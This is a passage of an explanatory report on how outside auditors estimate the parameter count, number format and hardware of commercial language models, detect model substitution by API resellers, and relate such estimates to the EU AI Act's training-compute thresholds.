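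The penalty can change which of two models appears larger. With no penalty, GPT-4.1, which almost never declines to answer, appears four times as large as Opus 4.7. With a penalty of two points, Opus appears slightly larger.

### The findings that survived

The replication supported the basic link between knowledge and size. Larger open models consistently recalled more of the obscure facts. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted scores better than active parameter count did. In Li's original data, total count explained 79% of the variation in these models' scores, while active count explained 51%.

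The advantage of the total count may be smaller than those percentages suggest. The two researchers pointed out that most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which left little variation for the active count to explain. The typical error in estimating size was 1.49-fold for the total count and 1.69-fold for the active count. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments are better evidence that knowledge depends on the total count, because they varied the architecture while keeping the facts the same.

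Li's other main finding also held up. Among 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, newer models scored no higher on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The estimated change was −0.1 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.08. The two researchers still found no clear change after adjusting for company and model family.

This makes recall a better measure of size than most benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Li found that models of a fixed size gained about 2 percentage points a month. Size estimates based on that test would be too high for newer models, because developers have learned to get better reasoning from the same number of parameters. However, the interval for recall doesn't rule out a slow decline. At the lower end of the interval, a model released a year after the calibration models would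 look little more than half its true size.

### Next-word accuracy on famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models on well-known texts instead of obscure facts. The 37 works, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, should be in almost every developer's training data. Nikolić showed each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and recorded how often it gave the correct next word. This method doesn't require another AI model to grade the answers or a choice of penalty. It used a few million input tokens per model, whereas NightVision's width estimates typically needed hundreds of billions.

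A model can sometimes guess the next word without having memorized the text. Nikolić therefore also measured accuracy on four recent, obscure works and recorded how much better each model did on the famous ones. The results for every text and fragment length gave 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then combined them into a single index z, the weighted sum that best separates the models. For 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size followed this curve:

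parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

A model with an index of 0 should have about 41 billion parameters, and each additional unit multiplies the estimate by about 1.86. The fit had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić estimated each model's size from a fit to the other models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

That is more accurate than Li's method, but Nikolić's test was also easier. It covered only dense models and a much narrower range of sizes. The two largest models both have 405 billion parameters and belong to the same series, Hermes, while the next largest has only 124 billion. When Nikolić left out one of the two, the curve was still fitted to the other, which is the same size.

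Nikolić also developed a test of which of two models is larger. It calculates the difference between the two models' accuracy on each of the 37 texts and checks whether one model's advantage is too consistent to be chance. Across all 342 ordered pairs of the dense models, the test detected 87% of the cases in which the first model was larger, and about 91% of its positive results were correct. A regulator who relied on a single positive result would therefore be wrong about one time in eleven.

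Both methods assume that different companies trained their models on the famous texts about equally often. To check this, Nikolić ranked the texts by how well each model continued them. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts. This is good evidence that the same texts are familiar to every model, but not that every model was trained on them equally often. If one company repeated all the famous texts ten times as often as its competitors, its model could remember them all better and still produce the same ranking.

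### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts and closed models

For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić estimated a lower bound on size rather than an exact size, because the curve is based on dense models and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each prediction. The lower bound is either half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the new model clearly outperforms in the pairwise test, whichever is higher.

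For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true total. It ranged from 11% to 86% of that total:

| Model | True total | Estimate from the curve | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 667 billion | 405 billion |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 trillion | 198 billion | 111 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 434 billion | 405 billion |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 302 billion | 151 billion |

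The result for WizardLM shows that the safety margin is necessary. Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't store more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so the estimate from the curve shouldn't exceed the true size. For WizardLM it was 72% too high, and the bound held only because Nikolić halves the estimate. An estimate more than twice the true size would have produced a false bound.

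Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models, including these:

| Model | Estimate from the curve | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 563 billion | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 638 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 435 billion | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 122 billion | 111 billion |
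| GPT-4o | 139 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 billion | 49 billion |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17 billion | 9 billion |

Nikolić's bounds for each company's models generally followed the expected order, with Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku. They also avoided an odd drop in Li's original estimates, from 158 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 65 billion for Haiku 4.5, which probably occurred because the newer model declines to answer more questions. Nikolić's bound rose from 35 to 49 billion between the same two models.

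The identical bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are weak evidence that OpenAI stopped making its models larger, though Nikolić interprets them as a sign of this. The pairwise test can return only the sizes of the dense models in the comparison. All three OpenAI models clearly outperformed Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, but did not clearly outperform the next larger model, which has 124 billion. MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters and got the same bound of 111 billion, so the OpenAI models could differ greatly in size.

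The bounds are compatible with most of the other estimates. GPT-4o's bound is below both Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters and Li's of 720 billion, so it doesn't show which is closer. GPT-3.5-turbo's bound of 9 billion is slightly above the 7 billion active parameters that Finlayson and colleagues inferred from the width. Both could be right if the model is a mixture of experts, but a dense model with 7 billion parameters would be smaller than the bound allows.

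Nikolić's method works only if the user can switch off reasoning, because a model that reasons first might work out the next word instead of remembering it. This requirement excluded Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series from Nikolić's study, and it would also exclude GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A regulator can still ask such models Li's questions, although reasoning can change the scores.

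### Extrapolating beyond the largest calibration model

The largest closed models may be far larger than any model on which these methods have been tested. Li's calibration set included very few models with a trillion parameters or more, and the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 1.6 trillion. The original estimate for GPT-5.5 was six times that. Li tested how well the method works within the known range by leaving out one open model at a time, but those tests couldn't establish whether the linear trend continues beyond it.

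Small changes in the slope would matter a great deal. At 1.6 trillion parameters, Li's original line predicts a score of about 60.3%, which is 11.6 percentage points below GPT-5.5's. The estimate depends on how many points a tenfold increase in size adds from there:

| Points added by a tenfold increase above 1.6 trillion | Estimated size of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23 trillion |
| 14.7 (Li's line) | 9.8 trillion |
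| 20 | 6.1 trillion |

The slope is likely to change. Li found that open models reach their maximum score on the first tier at about 70 billion parameters, on the second at about 120 billion and on the third at about 1.2 trillion. A larger model can gain points only on the remaining tiers. On the sixth tier, open models scored close to zero whatever their size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 1.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. That tier alone added 5.5 points to its overall score, which multiplied its estimated size by about 2.4. No calibration model shows how large a model has to be to earn those points.

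Training data could also explain part of GPT-5.5's advantage. If OpenAI's data mentioned obscure facts more often, GPT-5.5 could know more of them than an open model of the same size. The sixth tier has another problem, because Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to select its questions. Choosing questions that Gemini could answer inflated its score, so Li left it out of the main table of estimates.

Li calculated the 90% intervals from the scatter of the models already on the line, so they don't include the extra uncertainty in estimates above 1 trillion parameters. Li acknowledges this uncertainty and expects larger open models to reduce it.

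Nikolić's method has less of this problem because it reports lower bounds, but the largest dense model in the comparison still limits what it can find. The pairwise test can't return a bound above 405 billion parameters, even for a model with 10 trillion. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all reached that limit. Only Claude Opus 4.6 got a higher bound, 433 billion, which is half of an estimate that lies beyond the end of the calibrated curve. A bound of this kind could be evidence against a company that declared far too few parameters, but it can't show that a company declared too many.

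## Identifying the model, number format and hardware behind an API

If a service quietly sends some requests to a cheaper model, an estimate of width or size describes the wrong model or a mixture of two. Researchers have therefore also studied whether outsiders can tell if an API is running the model the provider named. Outsiders can often detect a substitute if it is very different from the named model and they have a trusted copy of the named model for comparison. They usually have no such copy when a developer serves its own closed model.

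### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses. For a prompt x, let P(y | x) be the probability that a model gives the answer y:

- honest service: P_served(y | x) = P_claimed(y | x) for every prompt
- substitution: P_served(y | x) ≠ P_claimed(y | x) for at least some prompts

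Suppose a trusted copy of the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" 87% of the time. About 87 of 100 answers from an honest service should then be "Paris", give or take three or four. A service that returned "Paris" only 75 times is probably running a different model, or the same model with different settings.

Longer answers are rarely identical, even when they come from the same model. A method called Model Equality Testing (MET) therefore measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then compares a group of answers from the service with a group from the trusted copy:

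difference = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

To check whether the difference could be due to chance, MET repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the difference. The service fails if the original difference is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

The test is only as good as the copy, and the available copy depends on who serves the model:

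| Service | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Open model at any host | the published weights, which the outsider can run |
| Closed model from a reseller | the developer's own API |
| Closed model from its developer | earlier answers from the same API |

Earlier answers can show that a service has changed. They can't show that it was running the documented model in the first place.

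### An audit of 24 resold models

Shadow APIs resell access to closed models, including in countries where the developers don't sell them, without saying how they obtain it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. The study compared eight models at each of three services with the developers' official APIs.

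The researchers used LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints (one model at one service), 11, or 45.83%, matched the wrong model:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | an earlier DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
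| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Three more endpoints matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones.

This many failures are unlikely to be random errors. When the researchers ran LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases. At that rate, fewer than one in 24 honest endpoints would fail. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions, and MET missed 19% on the same endpoints.

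The matches are weaker evidence of which model the services were running. LLMmap picks the closest model on its list even if the true one isn't there. It matched two supposed GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, but their answers were 1.6 and 1.8 times as far from LLMmap's reference for that model as the official endpoint's answers were from the one for GPT-5. The two endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, which would be surprising for a model with 9 billion parameters. In four of the 11 failures, the match was a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a reseller trying to save money would have no obvious reason to provide. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues accept that a match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

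An endpoint can also pass the identity check but give much worse answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. The researchers suspect that the services ran the right model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. Safety results also differed. With one technique for getting models to answer harmful requests, the official model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67.

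A substitute can nearly match the model it replaces on one benchmark and score well below it on another. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on the science test GPQA, close to GPT-4o mini's 45%, but 3% on the math test AIME 2025, where GPT-4o mini scored 14%.

These findings apply only to resellers. The researchers used the official APIs as the reference, so they couldn't have detected a model substitution by OpenAI or Google themselves.

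### Honest differences and quantized models

Two honest services can give different answers with the same weights. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to services running two open models and had them always choose the most likely token, to remove randomness from sampling. No service's full set of answers matched the set from the researchers' own copy of the model.

Rounding is one reason the same model can produce different outputs on different setups. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two standard ways of computing attention. With 32-bit numbers, every token's score agreed to within 0.0001. With BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely, the largest difference in any score averaged 2.08, and the most likely token changed on 8% of prompts.

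Serving software can also change a model's test results. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models in five software frameworks without random sampling. For Llama 3.2 1B, switching from the baseline to the LangChain framework changed scores by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Both used the same weights and engine, but LangChain handled the prompts differently. For Gemma 3 1B, the average changes were 1 point or less.

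Quantization can affect scores less than these legitimate differences do. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, rounding the weights of a 28-layer model to 8 bits changed the scores by at most about one unit, half the average gap between the two ways of computing attention in BF16.

Cai and colleagues found that quantization is almost undetectable in ordinary text. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80%.

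Other simple checks did little better. Asking models about themselves often revealed their family or developer, but produced the correct technical specifications less than 5% of the time. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%, but the 8-bit version scored higher on GPQA.

Model Equality Testing (MET) could detect some quantized models if they answered every request. When a quantized model answered only 20% of requests, the test flagged the service no more often than it would flag one that used only the claimed model. Comparing log-probabilities is much more sensitive, but Cai and colleagues point out that it requires a copy of the claimed model.

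A regulator checking a model's size may not need to detect quantization, because quantization doesn't change the parameter count. Detecting it matters more if the company reported safety results for the full-precision model but sells the quantized one.

### IRIS

Two audits published in 2026 try to detect substitution from text alone, even when a provider substitutes another model on only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presented the first, IRIS, in July. IRIS relies on language models being bad at producing random numbers. Each model has its own biases, which are visible in short strings of supposedly random digits.

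The auditor collects such strings from a trusted reference and from a library of possible substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognize strings that are unusual for the claimed model. Suppose 2% of the claimed model's strings count as unusual, compared with 60% of the substitute's. If the substitute answers 30% of requests, the share of unusual strings should be:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%

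In 80 requests, the auditor should therefore see about 16 unusual strings instead of one or two. The auditor can use the same numbers to estimate how often the provider used the substitute: (19.4 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2) = 30%. With IRIS, the auditor sets the thresholds and the number of requests before contacting the suspect service, and so can't keep testing until something looks wrong.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 requests, it detected 30% substitution in 85% of cases on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. Its estimates of the substituted share were usually close to the true value, with a bias of about 4 percentage points.

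The 85% average covers only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. The researchers excluded the other 54 because IRIS could barely tell the models apart. Many of these pairs contained closely related models, such as two GPT-4 models, or a Gemini and a Gemma model from Google. If IRIS missed every substitution in the excluded pairs, its average detection rate would fall to 68%.

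Rarer substitution takes more requests to detect. Halving the substitute's share of the answers roughly doubles the number of requests needed if its strings are distinctive, and quadruples it if they are similar to the claimed model's. Detecting 5% substitution would therefore take eight times as many requests as detecting 40% in the first case, and 64 times as many in the second.

IRIS can also be too sensitive. When researchers compared one open model at several hosts, IRIS could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs of hosts, which they attribute to quantization and software differences. This sensitivity is useful for finding a quantized copy, but an auditor who used one honest host as the reference might wrongly accuse another of substituting a different model.

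### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test designed to allow for these honest differences. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.

The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. In the earlier example, "Paris" had a surprise of 0.14 and "located" had 4.14. The average for the model's own choices is 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.80, so "located" is (4.14 − 0.44) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 4.6 standard deviations above average. API-TAIL does the same for a whole answer by adding up the excess surprise and the variance over all its tokens.

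An honest host may use a different temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. This raises or lowers the surprise of all the answers together. API-TAIL finds the temperature at which the answers look typical on average, then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above what is expected. It compares that count with a limit based on 16 to 19 honest configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and quantized weights. For one of the models, a service fails if more than seven of 200 short answers are too surprising.

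The researchers tested 26 ordinary endpoints serving two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. Each audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip. These were the detection rates when a substitute answered 10% of requests:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
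| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 89% | 100% |

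The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. When MET was calibrated for the same honest configurations, it detected none of the 10% substitutions the researchers tested it on.

The previous release of the claimed model was the hardest substitute to detect. With long answers from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected it at most 7% of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of 400 requests. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a developer that wanted to save money or manage a shortage of chips could easily substitute its own older model.

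Passing API-TAIL also doesn't show that a host uses full-precision weights, because the test is designed to accept some quantized versions as honest. A host can fail without substituting anything. One that openly added hidden instructions to prompts failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

Outsiders can't run API-TAIL on GPT or Claude because they don't have the weights. IRIS needs only a trusted source of answers, so outsiders could use it to check a reseller against OpenAI's API, but they would have no trusted source to check OpenAI's API against.

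### Tracking silent changes

An outsider without a trusted copy can still compare a service with its own past, as the log-probability check by Chauvin and colleagues does. They asked 189 endpoints from 10 providers for a single token every hour for more than four months.

Even an unchanged model gives slightly different log-probabilities each time, partly because the service processes each request alongside different requests from other customers. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 requests before and after each point in time, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

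Tests of live services found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models and one affected xAI's Grok 4. The tests found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI changed nothing, because the threshold for live services was deliberately much stricter than in the laboratory tests.

Nobody has confirmed what the 37 changes were. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At another host, Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the software that converts between text and tokens.

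A regulator could use this check to decide when to repeat a more expensive test. It would have to start recording when the company submits the model for evaluation.

### How rounding reveals the number format

Log-probabilities can also reveal the format in which a service stores the model's raw scores. Computers can represent only certain numbers, and shorter formats leave larger gaps between them:

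| Format | Bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers just above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.0078 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 8 | 0.125 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 8 | 0.25 |

An outsider sees these scores only after the service has subtracted the same constant from all of them. For example, a model using a format that can store only multiples of 0.25 might give three tokens scores of 2.25, 0.75 and −0.5. The constant is then about 2.5024, so the log-probabilities are −0.2524, −1.7524 and −3.0024. Adding 2.5024 to each of these arbitrary-looking numbers recovers the original multiples of 0.25.

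Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, search for a single constant that turns the log probabilities of 20 tokens into numbers that BF16 can store. If they find one, the model's original scores were almost certainly in BF16 or a coarser format. A BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarser version of FP8, so the chance that all 20 would fit is about 1 in 10³⁰.

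The researchers' blog post, *precision extraction*, gives the results for 100 prompts per model:

| Detected format | Models | Share of prompts that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | both Gemini 2.0 models tested (Flash and Flash-Lite) | 100% |
| FP32 | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 100% |
| BF16 | GPT-4.1 nano | 98% |
| BF16 | GPT-4o | 97% |

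The researchers couldn't verify these results with the companies, but in simulations with a small open model the method reliably identified most formats. Its main difficulty was distinguishing the two versions of FP8, and it misidentified E4M3 as E5M2 in 11% of cases.

The BF16 results are better evidence than the FP32 ones. The method reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits, so it would also report FP32 if a service stored its scores in BF16 and then adjusted them slightly using 32-bit arithmetic. Gemini 2.0's scores may therefore have been in a coarser format at an earlier stage.

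Neither result shows how the company stores the weights. A service can keep the weights in 8 bits and calculate the final scores in 16 or 32, so the finding about GPT-4o can't confirm or refute a claim that the company serves an 8-bit model. The method also needs several log-probabilities from the same prediction, which the leading companies' newer models rarely return.

### Identifying chips and software

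Rounding also depends on the order of the arithmetic, which varies between chips and between programs. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, illustrate this by adding 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5 and rounding to a whole number after each step:

- 100.4 + 0.4 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. Adding 0.5 gives 101.5, which rounds to 102.
- 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which rounds to 1. Adding 100.4 gives 101.4, which rounds to 101.

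Similar differences leave patterns in the last digits of a model's log-probabilities. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize these patterns, first in a white-box setting, where the tester knows the model and can run it on each candidate chip. The classifiers distinguished an Nvidia A100 from an A6000 with 100% accuracy. In a harder test with 18 combinations of chip, number format and attention software, they were 83.9% accurate, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In that test, the classifiers identified every BF16 combination correctly, but only about two thirds of the FP16 ones.

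These results carried over to more realistic services. On rented chips running standard serving software, the classifiers distinguished 16 combinations with 99.1% accuracy.

The black-box results for language models were much weaker. In these tests, the classifier had to work on models it hadn't seen in training, as it would with a closed model. It only had to distinguish between four number formats, and its accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers didn't test whether it could identify chips in this setting, so there is little reason to believe that outsiders could identify the chips behind GPT or Claude this way.

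The researchers could not tell some chips apart even when they had the model. Two older Nvidia chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, gave the same results in tests on image models. Batch size, the number of requests processed together, also affected the patterns, so the tester has to prepare separately for each common size. To check a claim about which chips run a model, a regulator would need a copy of the model to run on the declared chips.

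### The base model of Cursor's Composer 2

In one well-documented case, an outsider discovered that Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, had built a coding model on another company's base model. Cursor released the model, Composer 2, on 19 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described it as a new model from Cursor. Cursor's launch materials did the same and didn't mention the base model's origin, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

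Cursor acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, after an X user identified Kimi code in the product (Çelebi, 2026, *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*). Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison reproduced, and said that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership. eWeek reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted it was a mistake to leave Kimi out of the launch announcement.

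The discovery corrected a misleading impression but didn't expose a false technical figure. Cursor had also changed the model considerably. Cursor employee Lee Robinson said the base accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarizes a later paper in which Cursor described its methods. The company continued pretraining Kimi's published weights on code, then used reinforcement learning to train the model for programming tasks.

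The user identified the base model from a clue in the product, without using researchers' statistical tests. It isn't known whether IRIS or LLMmap would still have recognized Kimi after so much further training. Identifying the base model also revealed more about Composer 2's size than most estimates could. Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion parameters, and further training doesn't normally change that number, so Composer 2 should be the same size unless Cursor altered the architecture.

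## What outside tests can say about training compute

Composer 2 took more computation to produce than Kimi K2.5, even if the two models are the same size. An outsider who knew Composer 2's exact size couldn't tell how much more it took. This matters to regulators because EU law uses training compute, not size, to decide which general-purpose models face the strictest duties.

### The two thresholds in EU law

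The lower threshold is 10²³ operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with more than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose the figure because developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. However, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be.

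The AI Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence.

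Both figures still apply. The European Union's amendments to the Act, which took effect in July 2026, change Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51. The Commission can adjust the higher threshold itself. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so because tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵, but that it hadn't committed to an update.

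A very rough estimate of compute may be enough to classify the largest models. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030, and an estimate for one of these could be ten times too low and still put the model above the legal threshold of 10²⁵. Models trained with close to 10²⁵ operations are harder to classify.

Timing is another obstacle for outside tests. A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The duty to notify can therefore arise long before an outsider can send the model a prompt.

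### How companies may calculate compute

A company can use any method that it believes to be accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, as long as it documents its assumptions. The guidelines describe two methods. The first uses records of the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained an image model for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this gives:

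200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations

The second method uses the model's architecture. For large dense language models, the guidelines give an approximation that researchers usually write as:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of active parameters.

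Two of the Commission's examples show why size is a poor guide to compute:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The second model is less than a sixth as large as the first, but it took more compute, and only the second exceeds 10²³.

The total also depends on what a company has to include. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines make several exceptions:

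| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| pretraining and fine-tuning | evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose problems |
| generating private synthetic training data, including samples the company discards | generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| training any earlier model whose weights the company built on | training a larger model that the company distils into this one |
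| | exploratory research that only taught the staff something |

A company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that Moonshot's Kimi model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining. If Kimi also accounted for a quarter of the compute, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold for modifications. Outsiders can make this calculation only because Robinson disclosed the figure.

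### Estimating compute from size

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This figure, 9 × 10²⁴, is just below the 10²⁵ threshold. If an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. Even the 30% margin that companies are allowed would be too wide, since its range of 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ also spans the threshold.

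An outsider would struggle to estimate either number in the formula. Size estimates can easily be off by a factor of three, and tests of what a model remembers reflect total rather than active parameters. If the model in the example had 1 trillion total parameters, an outsider using that number would calculate 9 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the correct figure and well above the threshold.

The number of training tokens is even harder to find, because none of the published tests measures it. It makes a large difference to whether a model crosses the threshold:

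| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 167 trillion |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion |
| 400 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion |

Outsiders can't reliably infer the number of training tokens from a model's size, because developers have changed the ratio between the two. Erdil explains that until early 2023 they mostly tried to reach a given capability with as little training compute as possible. Because of research known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, they began to use more data and fewer parameters. As demand for AI services grew, developers also had reason to train small models for longer than those laws would imply, because small models are cheaper to run for many customers. Meta used much more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B, although the two are the same size.

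The public training summaries required by the AI Act give limited evidence about training compute. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If OpenAI trained Astra on all of that text at least once and the model has more than about 167 billion active parameters, its training exceeded 10²⁵ operations. A similar summary for a smaller model could not show that its training stayed below the threshold, because the "more than 10 trillion" bracket has no upper limit and the summary doesn't say how many times the developer trained the model on the text.

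If an outsider knew both active parameters and training tokens to within a factor of three, and the two errors were independent, the resulting estimate of training compute would be uncertain by a factor of about 4.7. For the model in the example, the range would be 1.9 × 10²⁴ to 4.3 × 10²⁵.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models generally become more capable when developers train them with more compute. An outsider could therefore use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much compute such a model would normally need, without estimating its parameter count or number of training tokens.

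Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to help compile its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It searched benchmark rankings for models that scored higher than models known to be just under the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. When a language model's developer had disclosed too little for a direct calculation, it estimated the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a high score doesn't show that a particular model exceeded the threshold.

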